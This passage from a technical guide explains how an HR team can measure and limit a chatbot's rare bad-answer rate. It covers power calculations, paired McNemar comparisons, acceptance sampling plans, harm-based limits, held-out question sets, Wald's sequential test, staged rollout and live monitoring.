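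For a failure rate near 1%, risk-weighted sampling of logs is the most practical choice. The HR team should begin with a random sample of perhaps 1,000 pilot answers. The ten or so bad answers will give a first estimate of the failure rate and show whether a proposed risk score ranks failures above ordinary answers. If most of the bad answers have low scores, the team should keep sampling at random until it has a better score.

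## Comparing versions and deciding on release

Suppose the HR team estimates a failure rate of about 1% from its first 1,000 pilot answers, and the engineers then build a version with a true rate of 0.5%. The new version would prevent 500 bad answers a month, but a test could easily miss the improvement. In 300 trials of each version, the old one gives three bad answers on average and the new one gives 1.5. The new version gives more bad answers than the old one in about one in six such tests, and the two tie in nearly as many.

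Statisticians usually plan a comparison so that it detects a real difference 80% of the time (its power) and finds a difference between equally good versions only 5% of the time. If the two failure rates are p₁ and p₂, each version then needs this many independent trials:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor of 7.85 comes from the 80% power and the 5% significance level. Detecting a fall in the bad-answer rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,700 trials per version, and grading both sets by hand would take nearly 800 hours. A fall from 10% to 5% takes only about 430 trials per version to detect.

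The team should therefore choose between versions mainly on its diagnostic set, where the assistant fails 10% of the questions. A better score there doesn't guarantee a lower failure rate in use, so the team still has to test the chosen version on a representative sample. That test only has to compare the version's failure rate with a fixed limit.

A team that must choose between versions on the basis of a few failures can still say how sure it is. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on the normal approximation are unreliable for the difference between two models in small tests. They recommend Bayesian methods, which also give the probability that one model is better. Suppose the old version gives two bad answers in 300 trials and the new one gives none in 300. With uniform priors, there is about an 88% chance that the new version has the lower failure rate. That may be enough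 to choose between two versions that cost the same, but it doesn't show that either is good enough to release.

### Running both versions on the same questions

A comparison is usually more precise if both versions answer the same questions, because some questions are hard for both. Here is an invented result for 2,000 randomly drawn questions.

| | New version good | New version bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
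| Old version good | 1,976 | 4 | 1,980 |
| Old version bad | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 1,990 | 10 | 2,000 |

The new version fixes 14 answers and breaks four. McNemar's test uses only these 18 questions. If the versions were equally good, each question would be equally likely to be a fix or a break, like a coin toss. Eighteen tosses split 14 to 4 or more unevenly only 3% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. If the team had used a separate set of 2,000 questions for each version and got the same totals, an exact test would have given about a 10% chance of a difference this large.

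The number of questions needed depends on how often the two versions fail together. If f is the share of questions that the new version fixes and b is the share that it breaks, the formula becomes:

n = 7.85 × [f + b − (f − b)²] / (f − b)²

| How the failures overlap | Questions fixed | Questions broken | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new version fails only where the old one did | 0.5% | 0% | 1,560 |
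| The old version also fails on 60% of the new version's failures | 0.7% | 0.2% | 2,800 |
| The failures are unrelated | About 1% | About 0.5% | 4,700 |

Using the same questions for both versions therefore cuts the number needed by at most two thirds. It helps most when failures are concentrated on particular questions and the engineers fix some of them, and hardly at all when failures are spread out. For example, two runs of an unchanged assistant with spread-out failures would disagree on about 2% of questions.

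In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found that treating the results as paired cut the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, with a range from 1.3 to 5.4. Those models got many questions wrong, often the same ones, so the saving may be different for rare failures.

Some people take the number of questions that a common power calculator gives for separate samples and multiply it by one minus the correlation between the two models. Kotawala also found that, with three of the five tools and formulas tested, this gives about half the right number. In one example, it gave 515 questions for a comparison that needed 1,028.

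A small test may have no chance of detecting an improvement. Even if every difference between two versions is a fix, McNemar's exact test requires at least six differences to reach the 5% level. When a new version halves a 1% failure rate without breaking anything, 300 questions will show only one or two fixes on average. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which compared ways of grading with language models on 400 pairs of answers, estimated that it needed 40 to 50 differing verdicts for 80% power. Two assistants that each fail 1% of the time would differ on at most about eight of 400 questions.

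When the team compares two versions with McNemar's test, it doesn't have to grade answers that are the same word for word, because both versions get the same verdict on them.

### A rule for release

A release decision can follow rules that engineers have long used to inspect batches of manufactured parts. NIST's *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?* defines a single sampling plan by two numbers, n and c. The inspector tests n items and rejects the batch if more than c are defective.

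For the HR assistant, the items are answers to randomly drawn questions. Passing any one of the plans below gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, because an assistant with a failure rate of exactly 1% would pass that plan only 5% of the time.

| Rule for release | Passes if true rate is 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bad answers in 299 | 5% | 22% | 47% | 74% |
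| At most 1 in 473 | 5% | 32% | 67% | 92% |
| At most 2 in 628 | 5% | 39% | 79% | 97% |
| At most 12 in 1,941 | 5% | 82% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Each row gives four points on an operating characteristic (OC) curve, which plots the chance of passing against the true failure rate. *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* recommends these curves for weighing the cost of a test against two kinds of wrong decision. Here, the team could release an assistant that is worse than its limit or hold back one that is better.

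All four rules give the same protection against releasing an assistant that gives bad answers 1% of the time, even though the last rule allows 12 bad answers. The first rule takes the fewest trials but holds back good assistants most often. When that happens, the engineers may spend weeks looking for a fault that isn't there, while employees wait for a tool that would help them.

NIST describes choosing two points on the curve and solving for n and c. The last rule in the table comes from requiring that an assistant with a true bad-answer rate of 1% pass at most 5% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5% pass at least 80% of the time. If the team can't run the 1,941 trials this rule requires, it can aim for a much lower true rate. An assistant with a rate of 0.1% passes the second rule 92% of the time.

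The team has to choose its rule before the test, because a standard that is lowered after every miss would never block a release. If the team plans for 299 clean trials and gets one bad answer, it could still report 80% confidence that the rate of bad answers is below 1%. Accendo Reliability, a site for reliability engineers, warns against changing the confidence level after a failure.

### Setting the limit from harm

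So far the limit of 1% has been arbitrary. A better limit starts from how much harm the company would accept:

limit = accepted harm per month / (questions per month × harm per bad answer)

Suppose a severe bad answer costs £400 on average, in lost pay and the time to put it right, and a moderate one costs £15. The company will accept at most £20,000 a month of severe harm and £12,000 of moderate harm. That allows 50 severe bad answers and 800 moderate ones. At 100,000 questions a month, the limits are 0.05% and 0.8%.

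A single limit on all bad answers would hide this difference. With 200 severe and 800 moderate bad answers a month, the assistant is at its moderate limit but four times over its severe one. The hamel.dev guide suggests reporting one pass rate for failures that should block a release and another for tolerable failures. Some harms, such as revealing a colleague's illness, don't convert easily into money, so the company may have to choose how many it would accept.

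The limit should also depend on what employees would do without the assistant. Suppose HR advisers grade 1,000 old helpdesk replies under the same rules and find three severe errors, a rate of 0.3%. An assistant with a severe error rate of 0.2% might be safer per question, but the helpdesk's rate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.06% to 0.87%.

If the helpdesk answered 20,000 questions a month, it made about 60 severe errors in total, while the assistant would make 200 because employees ask it 80,000 more questions. Employees already had some of these extra questions, but they used to guess, ask a colleague or search the intranet, and nobody knows how often that went wrong. The HR team could ask a sample of employees how they would have found the answer without the assistant, but this would give only a rough estimate.

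One cautious approach is to require that the assistant's rate of severe bad answers be no higher than the helpdesk's, and that it give no more than 50 such answers a month. Because the monthly cap is fixed, the allowed rate gets stricter as more employees use the assistant.

| Employees with access | Questions a month | Rate that gives 50 severe bad answers | Limit on the severe rate | Trials needed with no severe failure |
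|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 1% | 0.3% (the helpdesk's rate) | 998 |
| 20% | 20,000 | 0.25% | 0.25% | 1,197 |
| Everyone | 100,000 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 5,990 |

The last row would take about 500 hours to grade by hand. This problem is common, because a product usually receives far more questions in use than its developers can test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that the difference is often several orders of magnitude, so a test can miss failures that are certain to appear after launch, even if its questions are typical of real use.

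The HR team can reduce the harm as well as measure it. If most severe failures involve sick pay, the assistant could pass those questions to an adviser. It could also show employees the policy's exact wording and ask them to confirm with HR before taking unpaid leave. Both changes make the assistant slightly less useful, but they may help employees more than another 5,000 trials would.

### Reusing the same questions

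A test question becomes less informative each time the team uses it to improve the assistant. Suppose the engineers try 20 versions on the same 299 questions, and every version has a true failure rate of 1%. If the versions fail independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have a perfect score. The team would pick that version, and its score would wrongly suggest a failure rate below 1%.

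Repairing the failures and rerunning the same set causes a similar problem. Suppose 1,000 random questions produce ten bad answers. The engineers correct all ten, rerun the set and get none. The rule of three's upper bound of 0.3% doesn't apply to this result, because it assumes 1,000 fresh trials and the engineers have already fixed the failures these questions exposed.

How much the repairs help depends on whether the failures shared a cause. A method from I. J. Good and Alan Turing roughly estimates the rate of failures from faults not yet seen by dividing the number of faults that appeared exactly once by the number of trials. If the ten bad answers had ten different causes, the estimate is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. That matches the failure rate before the repairs, so the sample gives no evidence that they made a noticeable difference. If eight came from one outdated policy and the other two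 had separate causes, the estimate is 2 in 1,000, or 0.2%, so the team has probably removed the main cause. Treating these estimates as the failure rate after the repairs assumes that every repair works and none creates a new fault, so the team still needs to check with fresh questions.

The HR team should therefore divide its representative questions into two parts. The engineers can study the development part as often as they like. Someone else keeps the held-out part and runs it only on a version that is ready for release. Rewordings of one question, and questions that depend on the same passage, should go in the same part. Otherwise a fix made for the development questions could raise the held-out score without much improving the system's answers to other questions.

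If a version fails the release test, the engineers should see its bad answers, but those questions then move to the development part and the next version gets new ones. Before launch, the team can take new questions from unused helpdesk tickets or further pilot traffic, so it should plan for more than one release test. After launch, it can draw them at random from recent logs, which also keeps the test in line with what employees now ask.

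### Checking results before the test is over

People who grade 299 answers over several weeks will want to look at the results before they finish. If they stop as soon as the results look good, they will pass too many bad assistants. In the earlier example, extending a failed test from 299 trials to 473 raised the chance of passing an assistant that gives bad answers 1% of the time from 5% to about 7.6%. Extending it again to 628 trials and allowing two bad answers raises that chance to about 9%.

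*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies a remedy from clinical trials, which sets a stricter standard at every check of the results so that the overall error stays at 5%. On a leaderboard of models that handle images and text, stopping once a score was known to within 2.5 percentage points cut the cost by 80%. The method assumes roughly bell-shaped results and a number of checks fixed in advance. Rare failures don't produce bell-shaped results, and a margin of 2.5 points is too wide to be useful for a 1% failure rate.

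Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, works directly with pass/fail results. The HR team picks two failure rates, here the limit of 1% and a hoped-for rate of 0.5%, and keeps a running score of how much better the lower rate explains the results:

1. The score starts at 1.
2. Each good answer multiplies it by 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005.
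3. Each bad answer multiplies it by 0.005/0.01, or 0.5.
4. The team releases the assistant if the score reaches 20 and rejects it if the score falls to 0.2.

If the true rate is 1% or higher, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the team checks it. If the true rate is 0.5% or lower, the chance that the score ever falls to 0.2 is at most 1 in 5.

| Bad answers so far | Good answers needed for release |
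|---|---|
| 0 | 595 |
| 1 | 733 |
| 2 | 870 |
| 3 | 1,008 |

Suppose the only bad answers come at trials 200 and 500. The team releases the assistant at trial 872, after seeing 870 good answers. If three bad answers had come within the first 96 trials, the team would have stopped testing and rejected the version.

The fixed rule with similar guarantees, which allows at most 12 bad answers in 1,941 trials, uses all 1,941 unless a thirteenth bad answer ends the test early. The sequential test takes about 690 trials on average if the true rate of bad answers is 0.1%, 1,500 if it is 0.5%, and 850 if it is 1%. An assistant with a 2% rate usually fails within a few hundred trials. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten tests, likewise notes that the saving depends on how difficult the decision is. A single test can run much longer than the average, so the team may want to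 stop at 3,000 trials and treat an undecided version as not passing, which keeps the 5% guarantee.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends this idea using e-values, a family of evidence scores that includes the one above, because they limit false alarms under any stopping rule. The HR team's questions still have to be fresh and random, because the score can't correct for 20 rewordings of one question or for questions the engineers have already studied.

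### Releasing in stages

The team can first run a new version on live questions without showing employees its answers. Employees still see answers from the old version or the helpdesk, and the team grades these alongside the new version's. McNemar's test applies because both sets of answers are to the same questions. The new version's bad answers harm nobody at this stage. But the team can't learn how employees would respond to the new answers, such as whether they would ask a follow-up question or misread a condition.

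The team then gives access to a random 5% of employees. If it chose volunteers or head-office staff instead, the sample might contain few questions from shift workers, and the failure rate could rise when shift workers joined. At each stage, people grade a random sample of the live answers. As long as the version, the corpus and the mix of questions stay much the same, those results count towards the larger test that the next stage requires. If the team changes the language model or search method, it has to start the count again.

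A/B testing, which splits live traffic between two versions, is less useful for rare failures. Each employee sees only one version, so the two versions are not compared on the same questions, and the test again needs about 4,700 graded answers per version. Anthropic's engineers recommend A/B tests for outcomes that software records automatically, such as whether users return. The HR team could use one to see whether fewer employees contact the helpdesk after reading an answer.

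### Monitoring live answers

After launch, the team keeps grading random answers and needs a rule for when to act. The hamel.dev guide suggests investigating when the lower end of the confidence interval crosses a threshold, whereas the release rule requires the upper end to be below the limit. When neither condition is met, the results don't prove that the assistant is good enough or show that it has become worse.

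Suppose the team grades 500 random answers a month, which takes 42 hours, and sends an alert if ten or more are bad.

| True failure rate that month | Chance of an alert |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 3% |
| 2% | 54% |
| 3% | 93% |

The rule reliably detects a rise from 1% to 3% but misses a rise from 1% to 2% almost half the time. An assistant that stays at exactly 1% also has a 32% chance of setting off at least one false alert in a year. Risk-weighted sampling would help, but small rises would still be hard to detect. The earlier sample of 1,200 logged answers had a standard error of 0.24 percentage points, so a comparison between two such months has 80% power only when the rise is about one point, from 1% to 2%.

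Pinterest can detect much smaller changes because language models label 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day for each policy area. Dobi and colleagues explain that the company averages its estimates over seven days and compares one week with another. Its typical setups can detect relative changes of 5 to 6.5% in the measured rate, such as a rise from 1% to about 1.06%. When a weekly change exceeds the smallest change the sample can reliably detect, the system alerts the person on duty.

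Even with samples that large, most of the day-to-day variation in many areas comes from labelling decisions and changes in subject matter. The HR assistant's failure rate could similarly rise every January because employees ask about carrying over holiday, a topic it has always handled badly. The team should compare rates within each kind of question before blaming a new version.

A monthly sample is also slow to reveal new problems. If an outdated pension policy enters the corpus on the second of the month, hundreds of employees may get bad answers before anyone grades one. The team should rerun its tests whenever HR publishes a policy or the provider changes the model, and investigate complaints straight away. The hamel.dev guide also recommends reading 10 to 20 conversations a week, concentrating on unusual ones such as those with repeated attempts. Complaints and unusual conversations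 can reveal a new problem within days, but they can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

### Turning failures into tests

When someone confirms a bad answer, the team writes a record for that question and adds it to the regression set, which the engineers run after every change. A single pass doesn't always show that a repair worked. If a question failed half the time and the repair had no effect, it will still pass one run half the time, but it will pass ten runs in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts.

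The team has to keep these questions out of its failure-rate estimate. Suppose a month's random sample of 500 answers contains five bad ones, and employees report another 20. The estimated rate is 5 in 500, or 1%. Adding the complaints would give 25 in 520, or 4.8%, which is not a valid estimate for the assistant's answers overall or for the reported ones. Anthropic's engineers describe user feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems. A reported answer that is also in the random sample still counts there once.

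The opposite mistake comes later, when the assistant passes every question in a regression set that has grown to 300, and the engineers conclude that its rate of bad answers is below 1%. Passing 300 new questions would show that, but the engineers have already repaired the assistant on every question in this set.

Regression tests also cost money to run and take time to maintain. The hamel.dev guide advises running an expensive test less often, or retiring it, if everything keeps passing. It still recommends checking before each release for failures that would do serious harm, such as disclosing confidential information. The HR team could drop an old test about a form's name, but it should keep the test about why a colleague is on sick leave.
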